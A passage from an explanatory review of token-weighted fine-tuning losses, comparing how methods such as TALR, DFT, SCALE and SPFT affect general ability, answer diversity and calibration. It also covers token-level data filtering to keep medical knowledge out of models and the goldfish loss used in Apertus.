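At the higher learning rate, TALR kept 12 more points of general ability than standard SFT and scored less than 2 points lower in medicine. Standard SFT at a fifth of that rate kept 31 more points than it did at the higher rate and scored 2.4 points lower in medicine. A developer who can choose the learning rate therefore has little reason to use TALR at the higher one.

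At the lower learning rate, TALR gained 2.5 points of general ability but lost 3.3 in medicine. The trade-off varied by model. Gemma3-4B gained 4.2 points of general ability and lost 2.5 in medicine, while Qwen3-4B gained 0.4 and lost 6. Lin, Wang and colleagues recommend trying a small learning rate first and adding TALR only if the balance still isn't good enough. Their tables don't show whether standard SFT at a rate between the two would match TALR's best results.

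Lin, Wang and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens helps explain the medical losses. Before training, the models already predicted most tokens in the worked solutions with a probability near 1, yet they did badly on the test. In one example, the unlikely token was the number in a conversion factor for opioid doses, which the model had probably rarely seen in pretraining. The researchers suspect that a few such tokens limit the models' performance, and these are the tokens whose weight TALR lowers. They expect the model to learn them later, once training on easier tokens has made them more likely. When they trained only on tokens with a probability above 0.2, the share of tokens above that threshold grew from the first pass to the second. This may work for a step in a calculation, but training on easier tokens is unlikely to teach the model an arbitrary conversion factor.

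### When fine-tuning improves general scores

Li, He and colleagues, who developed SCALE, tested models' general ability after fine-tuning them on mathematics. The table gives average scores on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and OpenBookQA. Every method in the table trains a LoRA adapter.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
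|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| Standard SFT | 31.2 | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| EAFT | 32.2 | 41.7 | 48.4 |
| ProFit | 30.5 | 41.8 | 46.4 |
| TALR | 31.6 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| DFT | 31.8 | 41.0 | 45.6 |
| SCALE | 33.3 | 45.4 | 48.3 |

Li, He and colleagues call this a test of retention, but every method raised the average above the untrained model's. These models had not been instruction-tuned, so the mathematical solutions may have taught them to answer questions in a usable form. LoRA also limits how much a model can change. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the models in the medical experiment, could already follow instructions, so it had more of that ability to lose.

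On the two mathematics models, the weighting methods scored within about a point of standard SFT. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the three methods that favour likely tokens scored 1.7 to 2.6 points lower than standard SFT. DFT's loss came mainly from BBH, where it scored 49.3% and standard SFT scored 55.5%, while its MMLU-Pro score was slightly higher. EAFT, which weights by entropy, avoided the drop. A result from one model is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that favouring likely tokens protects a model's other skills.

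On the 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE raised the BBH score to 64.5%, from 49.1% with standard SFT, but its OpenBookQA score was 30.8%, below both standard SFT (35.4%) and the untrained model (34.4%). OpenBookQA scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which implies 500 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the 4.6-point fall from standard SFT is harder to dismiss. As in the mathematical tests, SCALE's results come from the gate range that scored best on the test questions.

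### Fewer ways to reach the answer

Average accuracy can rise while the number of problems a model can solve falls. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model has a 40% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Its average accuracy is 40%, and its Pass@8 is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. Another model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy is higher, at 50%, but its Pass@8 is also 50% because more attempts don't help.

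Hu and colleagues report both measures, averaged over five mathematical benchmarks. Anchored SFT adds a penalty to DFT for drifting from the model's original predictions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Pass@8 | Qwen3-8B-Base, average | Qwen3-8B-Base, Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 61.1 | 42.7 | 63.3 |
| Standard SFT | 33.9 | 57.5 | 36.4 | 56.3 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 49.8 | 42.1 | 58.5 |
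| Anchored SFT | 36.5 | 56.0 | 43.8 | 58.7 |
| TALR | 31.8 | 55.0 | 39.2 | 58.6 |
| PriFT-prob | 38.7 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 66.0 |
| SPFT | 42.7 | 64.7 | 47.8 | 64.9 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT raised average accuracy by 2 points over standard SFT but lowered Pass@8 by almost 8 points. Pass@8 fell on all five benchmarks, most of all on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems, where it went from 47.4% to 35.7%. The anchor in Anchored SFT recovered about 6 of the 8 points without lowering average accuracy.

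With Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT did better than standard SFT on both measures, but mostly because standard SFT had damaged the model. Neither method matched the untrained model's Pass@8. SPFT beat the untrained model on both measures with both models, and PriFT-prob did so with one of them. Weighting therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's range, and fixed weights from a frozen copy seem to do less harm than DFT's changing weights.

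One result is an exception to that pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 51.1% Pass@8 on Minerva Math when Hu and colleagues let the model that supplies SPFT's weights change during training, and 40.4% when they kept that model frozen. Over all five benchmarks, the run with the frozen model was ahead by less than a point.

The sampling settings probably exaggerate DFT's loss of diversity. Hu and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that make up 80% of the probability, so when a model gives one token more than 80%, the sampler always picks that token. This will happen more often with DFT than with SFT, and some of the DFT model's alternative solutions might return at a higher temperature. Measuring how many solutions DFT has removed would require sampling from the same models at several temperatures.

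Measurements of the predictions themselves don't depend on those settings. Besides entropy, which fell sharply under DFT, Hu and colleagues tracked the probability of each model's first choice and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the original model's. The DFT model quickly became confident and moved much further from the original than the SFT or SPFT models did. It moved this far even though DFT gives the most weight to tokens the model already predicts with high probability, because DFT pushes those probabilities towards 100%. A prediction that moves from 60% to 99% has changed a lot even if the first choice is the same.

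### Reinforcement learning from a narrower start

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, which needs the model to try different solutions. Methods such as GRPO compare several responses to the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If the responses are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. With eight responses per problem, a model that solves each problem 40% of the time will have this happen on fewer than 2% of problems. It will happen on every problem if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others.

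The Pass@8 results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B give a rough idea of the risk. DFT left 50% of benchmark problems without a correct answer in eight attempts, compared with 42% for standard SFT and 35% for SPFT. Reinforcement learning would have had no success to build on in those cases. (Training problems may be easier than the benchmarks, and a developer can raise the temperature to get more variety.)

Lin, Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy SFT makes a model's responses rigid, and that methods that preserve the original model's diversity might help reinforcement learning, but they don't test this. TALR, which they designed to preserve general ability, had a lower Pass@8 than standard SFT on one of Hu and colleagues' models and a higher one on the other, so it may not preserve diversity reliably. DFT's higher average accuracy could also give reinforcement learning a better start, despite its narrower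 range of responses. Running the same reinforcement learning on an SFT model and a DFT model and comparing the results would test this directly.

### Confidence and accuracy

Calibration is separate from diversity. A model that gives "late" a probability of 99% has very little entropy, but it is well calibrated if trains are late 99% of the time. Hu and colleagues' confidence curves therefore can't show whether DFT harms calibration. Li, He and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean adjusting the strength of an update.

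The formulas for the optimum do predict miscalibration of individual tokens. If trains are late 70% of the time, DFT drives the model towards 100%. TALR depends on τ. If τ stayed at 2, the model would settle at 84%. If it stayed at 0.5, the average push on the logit of "late" would be

$$q(1-q)(q-0.3),$$

where q is the model's probability for "late" and the floor has no effect. The push is positive only if q is above 0.3. A model that starts at 40% would end near 99.6%, where the floor of 0.01 stops it. A model that starts at 20% would end near 2%, even though most trains in the data are late. TALR would then have made the model's initial mistake worse. Real training mixes many contexts and τ keeps changing, so these numbers show a tendency at most.

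Users usually care more about whether the final answer is right, and theory gives no clear prediction for calibration on final answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each problem 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong ones. It is underconfident, because its most common answer is always right, and sharpening its predictions would improve its accuracy and calibration. If its most common answer were wrong on half of the problems, sharpening would make it confidently wrong on that half.

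Researchers could check calibration with the samples they already collect. They would measure how often two independent answers to the same problem match, then compare that rate with the share of answers that are correct. The match rate estimates the average probability the model gives its sampled answers, which equals average accuracy in a calibrated model. If answers match 80% of the time but only 40% are correct, the model is overconfident. A large gap would show that the model is miscalibrated, but equal rates wouldn't prove that it is calibrated, since overconfidence on some problems can cancel underconfidence on others.

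*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* reports that repeating training examples reduced hallucination in language models but worsened calibration. Repeating an example is similar to giving the whole example extra weight, so the result suggests that weighting could also harm calibration, but it doesn't test DFT or focal loss. Results from image classifiers are a poor guide to how these losses affect language models. A classifier that has memorised its training images is often overconfident, and a loss that flattens its predictions can correct that. A pretrained language model may already be well calibrated, in which case the same flattening would make it underconfident.

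### Keeping a subject out of the model

Selective loss can also keep a model from acquiring a dangerous skill. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such a skill. They trained models from scratch, at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, to know as little medicine as possible but still know biology.

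They compared two ways of filtering tokens. Loss masking is ordinary selective loss, with a weight of 0 on medical tokens. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the model's input. Both can filter just the medical part of a document that is mostly about something else, such as one sentence about food poisoning in an article on farming.

To find the medical tokens, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They identified 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker signal, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels to process the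 whole corpus. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

For the largest model, removal raised the loss on medical text to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. For dropping whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 30 times. The 7,000 figure is for removal, not for loss masking alone. The authors acknowledge that a high loss on medical text is partly to be expected when medical tokens are left out of the loss, so they also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models with questions.

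On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. In free responses to common health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. It slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million parameters, token filtering lowered biology performance less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

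The choice of tokens matters. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering out anything that might be medical, but this also made the models worse at everything else.

Medical knowledge was easier to restore after loss masking than after removal. The researchers fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered model. The loss-masked model needed 3 times as much text as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through an unlearning method, and the model trained with removal needed 13 times as much. Loss masking was probably weaker because a model can still form useful representations of tokens it reads but doesn't learn to predict, since they help it predict other tokens. A weight of 0 therefore doesn't keep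 all the information in a token out of the model.

Models trained with the two methods also differed in how well they learned to refuse medical questions. The model trained with removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can learn to refuse by distinguishing the kinds of token it has trained on from those it hasn't. Their filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so this mechanism wouldn't support separate rules for different forbidden subjects.

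It is uncertain how well the results extend to dangerous skills in much larger models. Medicine is easier to define than many dangerous skills, which may draw on ordinary chemistry or programming. A more capable model might also learn from the few passages a filter misses, or from information in its prompt. Rathi and Radford cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which found that filtering out whole documents containing stand-ins for knowledge about biological threats doesn't withstand attacks that supply the missing information in the prompt. They recommend combining filters with other safeguards.

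Weighting might also help protect existing refusals during fine-tuning. When a model has learned to refuse certain requests, a training example that complies with one will usually contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and a method such as DFT would limit their influence. The same method would also make it slower to teach refusals to a model that doesn't yet make them. The effect on safety therefore depends on the model's earlier behavior and needs to be tested directly for each method.

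### What developers disclose

The Apertus models, an open family from Switzerland, are a disclosed example of selective loss in pretraining. Their developers used the goldfish loss, which leaves a pseudo-random fraction of tokens out of the loss calculation to limit how much text the model can recite word for word. The text just before each token determines whether it is left out, so the same tokens are skipped in every copy of a passage. Otherwise, the model could learn from a second copy the tokens that were skipped in the first.

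Suppose the goldfish loss skips five tokens in a 100-token passage, and the model can guess each of them correctly half of the time. Even if the model had memorised the other 95, it would recite the whole passage about 3% of the time. Skipping a token gives no protection if the token is obvious from context. The goldfish loss doesn't choose tokens by importance, so its use in Apertus isn't evidence for weighting by difficulty or content.

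Leaving the prompt out of the loss in SFT is a much more common form of selective loss. Developers also disclose some filtering of pretraining data. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic filters for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. But filtering determines which data is used for training, not how the loss weights the remaining tokens.

If a technical report doesn't mention token weights, the developer may not have used any or may have chosen not to describe them. Access to the finished model doesn't settle which, because its parameters don't record the loss used to train it.
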